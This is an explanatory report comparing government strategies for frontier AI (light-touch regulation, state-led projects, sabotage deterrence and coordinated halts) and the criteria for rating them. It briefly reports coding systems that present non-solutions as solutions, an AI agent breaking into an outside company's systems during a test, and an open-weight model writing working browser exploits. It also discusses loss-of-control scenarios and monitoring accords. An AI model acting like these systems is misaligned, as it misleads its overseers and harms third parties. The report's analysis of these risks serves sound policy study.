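# Comparing government strategies for frontier AI: safety, proliferation and arms races

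## What is being compared and why it is hard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are models that write software, answer expert questions in most fields and work through long tasks on a computer. A few private companies, led by American ones, build them. Governments have to decide how much of that work to leave to those companies. Some proposals would leave them nearly all of it. Others would have a government take over development, threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects, or agree with other governments to stop.

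The stakes come mostly from AI systems that do not exist yet. Writers worry above all about superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled definition, but most people use it for a system that roughly matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Whether a government should regulate, race, threaten or negotiate depends a good deal on what such systems would do and who would have them first.

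### How a frontier model is made

A model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends far more on adjustable numbers than on rules written by a programmer. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Training sets their values in two stages, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The network first learns language and knowledge of the world from a large share of the text on the internet. It then learns by trial and error, in a process called reinforcement learning, where it attempts increasingly difficult problems and feedback on the results strengthens whatever worked.

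Both stages use compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), data, and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model). Training produces the model weights, the final values of the numbers that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model.

Compute is the easiest of these for a government to monitor because it is physical. Chips have to cross borders, and the buildings that house them give off heat. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite photographs, mainly by counting the cooling units on the roofs. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (a chip from the American company Nvidia, commonly used as a yardstick), or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2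 in Tennessee. The margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the estimate is rough, and the photographs cannot show what the chips are computing.

American export controls work on the same input by limiting the chips and chipmaking equipment that Chinese firms can buy. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

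Data is harder to restrict because so much of it is public. It also includes the outputs of other developers' models, which a developer can use to train its own (a practice known as distillation). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, lists three American inputs that Chinese companies have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of the best American models. The US government and American labs moved to block all three in November 2026.

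Algorithms and weights are information, so an employee can carry an idea to a competitor, and an intruder can copy a file of weights while the owner keeps the original. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to keep out the most capable state hackers. Such theft is one route to proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capability to more states, companies or individuals. A company can also spread capability legally by publishing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and no government can recall the copies afterwards.

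### Four strategies and four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts the possible strategies into four categories, though other published lists divide them somewhat differently. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think building superintelligence soon would likely lead to human extinction. That view is relevant to how they assess the strategies, but the four categories are useful whether or not the reader shares it.

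Under light-touch regulation, companies lead development and the state imposes few binding limits. Current law and practice are closer to this strategy than to any of the others. The strategy brings economic benefits quickly and gives other countries less cause for alarm.

In a state-led project, a government directs frontier AI development itself, usually to gain or keep a lead. In the version Barnett and Scher examine, the United States races to build superintelligence before China does, then uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others.

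States could also hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The best-known version of this approach is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors described in 2025. Under MAIM, development would stay slow because each side could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

The last course is a coordinated halt, an international stop or long slowdown of frontier development. Each party needs a way to verify that the others are complying, since the obvious way to cheat is a covert project. Barnett and Scher favour this course, but they ask governments to build the means of stopping first and decide later whether to stop.

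A government choosing among these strategies is trying to avoid four outcomes. *Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. A related but small and harmless problem already exists. Kreps and colleagues describe coding systems that sometimes produce something a human will mistake for a solution when they have not solved the problem. A catastrophe would require a system with the same fault and enough ability to resist correction, and people disagree sharply about how likely that is.

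*Misuse* means that people use AI to cause mass harm. Biological weapons are the standard worry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a cyberattack example from a researcher's test in October 2026, in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

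*War* could start if the leaders of a nuclear power became convinced that a rival's AI would soon be able to locate and destroy their whole arsenal. They would then have a reason to attack first, while the arsenal still worked. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could ever make such a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker cannot rehearse it and the defender can use decoys and move its weapons. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that the fear alone could start a war even if Fearon is right.

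*Lock-in* means that a harmful distribution of power or set of values becomes very hard to reverse. For example, the people running a national AI project that wins the race might use it to crush opposition at home and competing projects abroad, creating a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

Comparing these strategies is hard partly because reducing one danger can increase another. Barnett and Scher expect a state-led project to keep AI away from terrorists better than light-touch regulation would, but also to make war more likely. Two people who agree on every fact could still choose differently if one most fears misuse and the other most fears war.

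### Why states race

Two governments that both prefer to develop AI slowly and carefully can still end up in an arms race, each speeding up because it fears the other's lead. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in a 1978 article. One state might build a large data centre to help defend its networks. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the data centre is for defence or attack, assumes the worst and builds one too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. After a few rounds, both states see waiting as dangerous, and a conflict can follow even if neither wanted one.

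Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI meets the first condition almost perfectly, because the skill that lets a model find a vulnerability in a browser helps both the engineer who wants to patch it and the spy who wants to exploit it. It is less clear that AI meets the second. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, while Fearon's argument about nuclear forces supports the opposite conclusion, so whether attacking is easier may depend on the weapon.

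Sarah Kreps, who applies Jervis to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Progress is made in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The rooftop photographs qualify this a little, since a rival can see the buildings, though not whether somebody inside has found a better algorithm.

Kreps argues that if ambiguity makes states miscalculate, then the long, unclear period before AGI is the dangerous one, and getting through it quickly and openly would be safer than prolonging it. Brundage argues nearly the opposite, that speed makes developers cut corners. He has some evidence, since companies that once held a finished model for months now give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. As he read them in 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included a statement that the company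 might relax its safeguards if competitors did.

Kreps's argument is weakest in its reliance on openness. It requires rivals to see each other's test results and the scale of each other's training, but competition intense enough to be fast gives all of them a reason to hide this information. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while another hides may be worse off for it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

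On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare releases over time. On a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, it shares the top score with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google is close behind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon drew level with Fable 5.2's predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

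How close current models are to AGI depends on the test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and called Fable 5.2 "almost" there, with gaps in odd places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. These findings are compatible because a model can do most parts of a job very well and still fail at the job as a whole.

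For a comparison of strategies, the gap between the leader and the rest matters at least as much as how capable the leader is. Lead time is how long the leader could slow down before a rival catches up. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mantell and Stewart estimate a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

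These numbers are only a rough guide to lead time. They exclude any stronger models the companies have not released. Using them to estimate lead time also assumes that a follower would keep up its pace after the leader stopped, which it might not if part of that pace comes from training on the leader's outputs. Still, the gap between models is a matter of months, while the gap in chip output is twenty-five-fold. An advantage in compute has so far produced a much shorter lead than its size would suggest, perhaps partly because of smuggled and rented Nvidia hardware.

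The same gap measures how soon a dangerous ability reaches everyone. Moonshot voluntarily reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working exploits before releasing the weights, as Maier describes.

### Why nobody can run the experiment

A medical researcher can compare four treatments by giving each to a different group of patients and counting the survivors. Government strategies for frontier AI are harder to compare because there is only one world to try them in, and a strategy that ends in extinction or permanent dictatorship leaves no chance to try another.

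No one has yet seen the outcomes that matter most, and the record so far is too short to offer much reassurance. Under a strategy that carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 35% chance of ten years without one (0.9^10). The record also comes from systems weaker than the ones people fear.

Each government's result also depends on what the others do. An American order to stop training might start a coordinated halt if China issued one too, but would use up the American lead if China did not, even though American companies would face the same order either way. One strategy can also turn into another. Barnett and Scher doubt that light-touch regulation can last once AI matters enough to militaries, so anyone who assesses it is partly assessing whatever strategy replaces it.

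So the published comparisons rest on indirect evidence, most commonly expert ratings. Barnett and Scher grade each strategy low, middling or high on each danger, and say that the grades come from their own analysis. Such grades are only as good as the forecasts behind them, and those forecasts vary widely. Within a single volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

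Formal models, mostly from game theory, make the assumptions explicit. The modeller writes down what each state can do and what it stands to gain or lose, then works out how the states would behave. Even if the reasoning is valid, the gains and losses may be guesses. In role-playing games, people play governments in an invented crisis and sometimes make moves that no analyst had thought of, but each game has few players and no real stakes.

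History offers evidence of how real governments act when they are afraid. Much writing on AI draws on the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was deeply unsure of the other. The comparison has limits, because inspectors can count missiles but not software.

The only evidence about AI itself comes from the record of current policy, such as how export controls have affected Huawei or how competition has affected the time companies spend on testing. All of this evidence comes from a period when people could still switch the systems off.

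## Defining the options and the criteria

Comparing strategies requires a list of options and criteria for judging them, and both affect the result. A strategy missing from the list cannot be chosen, and criteria that cover only dangers will tend to favour whichever strategy slows AI down most.

### How published comparisons divide the options

Barnett and Scher's four scenarios differ mainly in what restrains dangerous AI development. Very little restrains it under light-touch regulation. In the other three scenarios, the restraint is American dominance, the fear of sabotage, or an agreement. Barnett and Scher offer the scenarios as illustrations and expect reality to be a mixture of them.

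Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in March 2025, contrast their approach with three others. A hands-off strategy puts no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. A moratorium stops development, immediately or when tests find a hazardous ability. A monopoly strategy gives a single project sole control of the most advanced AI. Their strategy combines MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

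*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, also sets out three options. Strategic Advantage is close to a state-led project, and Global Moratorium is close to a coordinated halt. The third, Cooperative Development, uses national and international law to give trustworthy developers an advantage, and they build AI systems that protect everyone else from dangerous ones. Companies stay in the lead, as they do under light-touch regulation, but the rules are binding.

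RAND has published two lists of archetypes, or simplified model strategies, for AI. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents and then set out six archetypes. The table's labels for these six come from a summary written by ChatGPT, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, so RAND's own wording may differ. A longer RAND paper from September 2026 has seven archetypes in three families. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes them in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

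| Comparison | Light-touch regulation | State-led project | Threat of sabotage | Coordinated halt | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Light-Touch | US National Project | Threat of Sabotage | Off Switch and Halt | |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Hands-off | Monopoly | MAIM (part of their own strategy) | Moratorium | Keeping AI from terrorists; competitiveness |
| Martin and colleagues | | Strategic Advantage | | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |
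| Mazarr and Agachi | | | | | Technology leadership; spreading AI through the home economy; dominance of global AI networks; domestic safety; benefits for Americans; benefits for the world |
| RAND 2026, via Clark | Acceleration; Preparedness | Dominance | Deterrence | Moratorium | Co-Development; Continuity of Society |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Acceleration and Preparedness, for example, share the light-touch regulation column because neither relies on binding limits, so a single rating covers both even though they are quite different policies. Under Acceleration, the government trusts markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe. Under Preparedness, companies make voluntary commitments, release models in phases and report incidents, while the country builds up its ability to recover from accidents.

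Deterrence is also hard to classify. Under MAIM, each side threatens the other's projects. RAND's version is close to a halt imposed by force, because the United States stops its own frontier development above a set threshold and then does whatever it takes to end foreign programmes, including destroying them.

RAND's family names can also mislead. "Coexistence" means people living alongside advanced AI, not peace between states. The coexistence family therefore includes both Dominance, in which the United States leads and suppresses everyone else, and Co-Development, in which the United States and China build safe superintelligence together. The denial family contains Moratorium, Deterrence and Continuity of Society, which is a plan for scattered, self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI attack, to be used when everything else has failed.

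Mazarr and Agachi's six archetypes fall outside the columns because they are about what a country should try to get out of AI, while the other lists are about how fast AI should advance and under whose control. A government could spread AI through its economy while either regulating lightly or running a national project.

Two other publications from 2026 add options. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself and its AI industry harder to hurt, whatever course AI development takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, American presidential candidates campaign on five competing plans, which SmarterX, a company blog, lists. Plan A is a verified slowdown through international cooperation, and Plan S is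 a global shutdown. Both would count as coordinated halts in the table, although only Plan A allows AI to keep advancing. The table has no column for Plan C, in which the United States uses up its lead on strong safety regulation.

Four categories are still a reasonable number to work with, provided that each rating comes with a description of the version it applies to.

### What an option has to specify

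Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, complains that most published proposals stay abstract to fit many possible futures. Contradictions can stay hidden, Larsen argues, because nobody has worked through the proposals' trade-offs in even one of those futures. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2040* and so has a stake in the argument, but Barnett and Scher also found earlier accounts of these strategies "often vague".

A strategy's description has to say who acts before anyone can rate it. RAND's archetypes are strategies for the United States, while Martin and colleagues' strategies are for a community of researchers and advocates who want to influence Western governments, international bodies and AI companies. A coordinated halt needs at least two governments, so a description that names only the United States is incomplete.

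Defining a strategy also means specifying what it restricts, such as training large models, making chips, publishing research, releasing weights or using existing models. Martin and colleagues point out that if a moratorium stops frontier research but lets chips keep improving, developers can run new algorithms on much faster hardware when it ends, and AI may advance suddenly. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. A moratorium that also covered chips would avoid most of the problem, but would cost more and be harder to agree on.

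Wishful thinking gets in most easily through assumptions about what rivals will do. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* separates the options open to governments from "strategic parameters", which are features of the world such as how fast AI will advance or who is likely to build it first. An American president can start a national project, but cannot choose for China to be two years behind and unwilling to sabotage it. Anyone who rates "a national project with a secure two-year lead" is rating a choice and a piece of luck together. Martin and colleagues partly avoid this by varying two parameters separately from the strategies: the time left before transformative AI, and the difficulty of alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

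The definition of each strategy should also cover how it starts and ends. Barnett and Scher would begin a halt when there is enough political will and keep it in place until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely, which could take decades. They say little about what comes afterwards, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. *AI 2040* is more specific and gives enough detail to debate. In its plan, the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country also deliberately leaves the others able to destroy its compute.

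A halt also shows how a vague definition can make an option look better than it is. A panel asked to rate "an international halt", with no further details, might rate the risk of war as low because it pictures the United States and China signing a treaty. It might then rate the risk of loss of control as low because it pictures a world where nobody is training dangerous models.

Suppose a third country has a large data centre and refuses to sign. If the treaty members leave it alone, it can keep training dangerous models, and the low rating for loss of control is wrong. If they force it to stop, perhaps by bombing the data centre, the low rating for war is wrong. The vague halt did well because the panel rated the risk of war as if members would tolerate refusers, and the risk of loss of control as if they would not.

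Barnett and Scher rate their proposed halt low on both dangers. They specify that it is global and collectively enforced, so countries would act against any that refused. Their low rating for war therefore depends on a forecast, which may be right, that few rivals would need to be coerced or that those rivals would give way quickly.

### Dangers and the factors behind them

Barnett and Scher use the four dangers (loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in) as their main criteria. They also list three factors that make these dangers more likely: racing, proliferation, and new technologies the world is unprepared for, such as weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Four other factors make them less likely: cooperation between countries, security around model weights and algorithms, the ability to slow down or stop AI development, and alignment research.

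Racing is on the list as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself, because developers in a hurry take less care, do less alignment research and miss signs of danger. A race that hurt nobody would waste money, but it would not be a catastrophe.

One factor can contribute to several dangers. Proliferation makes misuse more likely because more people have access to dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher think it also makes loss of control more likely, because a pause is harder to arrange when more groups can do frontier development. Factors can also worsen one another. Poor security leads to theft, which brings more competitors to the frontier and speeds up the race.

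A comparison that scores factors alongside dangers will count some harms twice. The following example uses invented numbers, and a higher score means more danger.

| | Light-touch regulation | State-led project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | 6 |
| Misuse | 7 | 2 |
| War | 3 | 6 |
| Lock-in | 4 | 5 |
| **Total for the four dangers** | **20** | **19** |
| Racing | 5 | 8 |
| **Total with racing added** | **25** | **27** |

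The state-led project rates as slightly safer on the four dangers alone, but as more dangerous when racing is added as a separate criterion. The ranking changes even though the rater has learned nothing new. The project got a 6 for war largely because it would start an arms race, so scoring racing separately counts the same arms race twice.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the factor drives the dangers. If each point of racing adds half a point to war and half a point to loss of control, racing already has a weight of one in the total. Giving it its own row doubles that weight to two, even though nobody decided that racing should matter twice as much.

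Barnett and Scher's summary makes it easy to count a risk twice by accident, because it prints pros and cons next to the ratings. The cons of a national project include "arms race", and those of light-touch regulation include "corporate racing" and "proliferation". Barnett and Scher do not add these cons to the ratings, but a reader who marks an option down for its high war rating and again for its arms race counts the race twice.

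Factors are still useful because they are much easier to observe than dangers such as an AI-related war in 2031, whose probability nobody can measure. For example, people can count how many weeks companies spend testing a model before release, and that count is evidence for the rating on loss of control. If a factor causes harm that the four dangers leave out, such as the money an arms race wastes, a rater can score that harm separately.

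The dangers can overlap too. Barnett and Scher's definition of misuse includes harm that incautious people cause by accident. If a careless company releases an AI system that escapes its control and kills many people, the event fits both misuse and loss of control. A rater has to choose one category for such an event and use it for every strategy.

Martin and colleagues instead rank their criteria. The first is to avoid human extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing. The second is to avoid mediocre lock-ins, such as a surveillance state under an unaccountable elite where most lives are still worth living. The third is to avoid any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values, because it would rule out something better. The last is to leave room for further moral and political progress. The later criteria matter once a strategy has met the earlier ones.

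An ordered list avoids adding up scores, which is an advantage when the scores are guesses. It also ranks extinction as worse than a dull dictatorship, while four equally weighted dangers treat them alike. But it has no separate entry for war, which Martin and colleagues want their criteria to help weigh against the other threats. A war that killed a hundred million people but left the world's political systems much as they were would have no obvious place on the list. And if the order is strict, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any amount of dictatorship, a conclusion many people would reject.

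### Criteria that are often missing

**Delayed benefits** are the most important omission from a list of dangers only. A permanent halt would score very well on such a list. Barnett and Scher name fast economic benefits as an advantage of light-touch regulation and slow benefits as a drawback of a halt, but they rate the options only on dangers.

One way to include benefits is to measure them in the same unit as the harms. Suppose a ten-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, so ten million lives are lost. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one eighth of a percentage point would save the same number on average. The million is invented, but the calculation shows why people disagree. Someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction will expect a successful halt to reduce the risk by far more than an eighth of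 a point, and will consider the delay a minor harm by comparison. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand will think the delay is the greater harm, because the halt would save at most 800,000 lives on average. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk, though they would also gain from medicine arriving sooner.

Martin and colleagues use **feasibility** to mean the chance that governments adopt a strategy, not the chance that it works once adopted. They judge Cooperative Development easiest to get adopted and a moratorium hardest, then set this aside and compare all three strategies as if each were feasible in principle. That is a sensible way to find out which strategy would be best if it were available, but it isn't enough for a government to decide which one to attempt.

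A government deciding whether to attempt a strategy needs to know what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose a halt has a one-in-five chance of holding. If it held, the risk of catastrophe would be 5%, and if it failed, 30%. The overall risk from trying is then 25% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%). A modest strategy that governments would certainly adopt, with a 20% risk, would be the better choice, even though its risk is four times that of a successful halt. The chance of success can change, however. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means of stopping in advance partly because that would make a halt more likely to succeed. A rating based only on today's odds would understate the value of such preparation.

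**Legitimacy** concerns whether the people and countries affected by a strategy have reason to accept it. Barnett and Scher list it as an advantage of a halt, and list breaking international norms as a drawback of a national project. Countries are more likely to resist an arrangement they think is unfair, but the ratings for war should already reflect that. Many people would also object to one government deciding the future of AI for everyone even if nobody resisted, and a separate legitimacy rating should cover only this objection.

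**Reversibility** is valuable because governments will know more about AI in two years than they do now. Martin and colleagues think a government that starts with Cooperative Development can later switch to either of the other two strategies. Switching away from Strategic Advantage is much harder, because a country that has spent years racing its rivals will struggle to win their trust. A government may be able to move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, depending on the hardware overhang.

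A single policy can be irreversible even within a cooperative plan. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader objected to making all AI research public because a government that changed its mind could not make the research secret again. Frelinger and Mueller also give weight to keeping options open, and RAND's paper of September 2026 builds its recommendation around it. But members have little reason to trust a halt that any of them can easily leave.

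**National advantage** is a common aim of governments but a difficult criterion to use, because one country's advantage is another's disadvantage. If a strategy scores well for the United States, China will respond, and the description of what rivals do has to include that response. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests a measure that partly avoids this problem. A country does well if it accumulates large net benefits from AI, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Two countries can both do well by that measure, and careful risk management becomes a way to compete. The measure suits accidents that a country can recover from, but subtracting the losses from extinction from economic growth makes much less sense.

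### How the aim shapes the list

Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to change which countries are strong, much as an industrial revolution would, and want the United States to have a strategy for that whole change. Because they start from national power, their archetypes are different ideas of national success, such as inventing the best technology, using it most widely or controlling the networks on which other countries depend. They include an archetype for safety but none for stopping AI development, since it is hard to present a halt as a way to benefit from an industrial revolution.

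Barnett and Scher start from the danger of extinction, so their scenarios differ in who could stop dangerous development and how. None of them covers the United States falling behind because its hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption may be the main worry for someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, but it is a small one for someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

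RAND's 2026 paper combines the two aims. According to Clark, its authors want to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with some control over its future. The options therefore range widely, from Acceleration to hardened settlements for survivors. They include a global moratorium, which the United States would pursue if conditions favour it.

These differences are between individual papers more than between the institutions behind them. Frelinger and Mueller also wrote for RAND, and their first priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI. Barnett and Scher say their report gives their team's view, not that of MIRI as a whole.

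The two aims overlap considerably, because Americans would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. They conflict when a strategy would make both American dominance and catastrophe more likely, or when a slowdown would make the world safer but end the United States' lead. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* analyses this conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reasons for acting. Some apply to everybody, such as the badness of suffering, while others depend on a person's role or commitments, such as a president's duty to American citizens. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and that reasoning could not remove the tension between them.

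*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two requirements meant to be acceptable to all sides: conditions in which people can live alongside advanced AI and keep meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between competing powers to build those conditions. Both are useful as minimum standards, but they will not settle how the strategies rank, because they are broad enough that supporters of a national project and supporters of a halt could each say that their strategy meets them.

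All five lists in the first table mainly cover what the United States or its allies should do. A government in India or Brazil would have to consider options that none of them include, such as joining somebody else's AI project or selling electricity and data-centre sites to both sides.

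## Assessing light-touch regulation

Light-touch regulation leaves most decisions about safety to the companies that build AI. Its supporters think customers, courts, shared standards and quick fixes to faults will make those companies careful enough, and that defensive technology will limit the remaining harm. Barnett and Scher disagree, rating the strategy high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and lock-in.

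### Where the safety would come from

Customers can switch to a competitor when a company's model fails them, so the company has a strong incentive to fix faults they notice. That incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a security test. Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in the test and could not have avoided the break-in by buying from a competitor.

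Liability fills some of that gap, since outsiders can sue. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. If the model caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit. Liability therefore works best for harms that are common and moderate in size.

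Voluntary standards let companies take the same precautions, so that none loses business by being careful. The standards last only while each company expects the others to comply, and several companies' safety policies already let them relax safeguards if a competitor does.

The software industry ordinarily relies on rapid correction, which means releasing a product, watching what goes wrong and repairing it. This approach matters most in RAND's Acceleration archetype. It works only if someone notices the fault and the damage is small enough to recover from.

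Defensive acceleration means investing heavily in technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and more secure software, so that defence keeps ahead of attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up everywhere, especially against biological weapons. They think strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies would help, but these would require a much more active government, so the strategy might no longer count as light-touch.

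### The best case for it

The most persuasive argument for a light touch is that society will change more slowly than AI improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to look for ways to speed up drug testing, such as removing barriers to testing by computer simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

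If change is gradual, institutions have time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also expect very capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a defence that relies on keeping models away from criminals will eventually fail. A hospital with good backups, by contrast, can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used.

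Jackson's case for competing through resilience draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. A country that recovers well from AI accidents could overtake the country that built the best models first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the competition with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. On that view, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth less, and there is less reason to take risks to keep it.

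Some supporters go further and think restraint does more harm than good. Restrictions delay benefits and can keep useful tools from defenders as well as attackers. Kapoor and colleagues complain about resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 20,000 more deaths. The argument is good for cars, because a manufacturer can recall a bad model after a few crashes, but weaker for a technology whose first serious failure might be impossible to reverse. In RAND's 2026 paper, as Clark summarises it, the case for acceleration depends partly on how close AI is to becoming that dangerous.

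The argument from slow change also has a gap, because the obstacles that delay AI's benefits often don't delay its harms. A new drug developed with AI needs a regulator's approval, for example, but a hacker can use AI without anyone's permission. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this is why they want more spending on resilience. But somebody has to pay for it, and a company has little reason to spend money protecting hospitals from its competitors' models.

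Their programme is therefore closer to RAND's Preparedness, which plans for recovery from accidents, than to Acceleration. Clark thinks the United States mostly follows Acceleration, and compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. So the best argument for light-touch regulation largely supports a version the United States has not yet adopted.

### The rules in December 2026

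The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

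The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The table's information about the laws comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published account of how it tests for and deals with severe risks.

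| Rules | Status | Main content | Light-touch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal safety team, outside auditor and a roadmap for controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027; board committee to aim to meet by the same date | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Yes |
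| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes, though audits move it towards the edge |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | No, though enforcement has barely begun |
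| China's rules | In force, with private companies building the models | Security assessments for many public services, controls on content, national targets for adoption | No |

The state laws are light-touch because they mostly require companies to disclose what they do. A company that publishes an honest but weak framework can still train and release its model. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its maximum fine for the same company is at least fifteen times as large.

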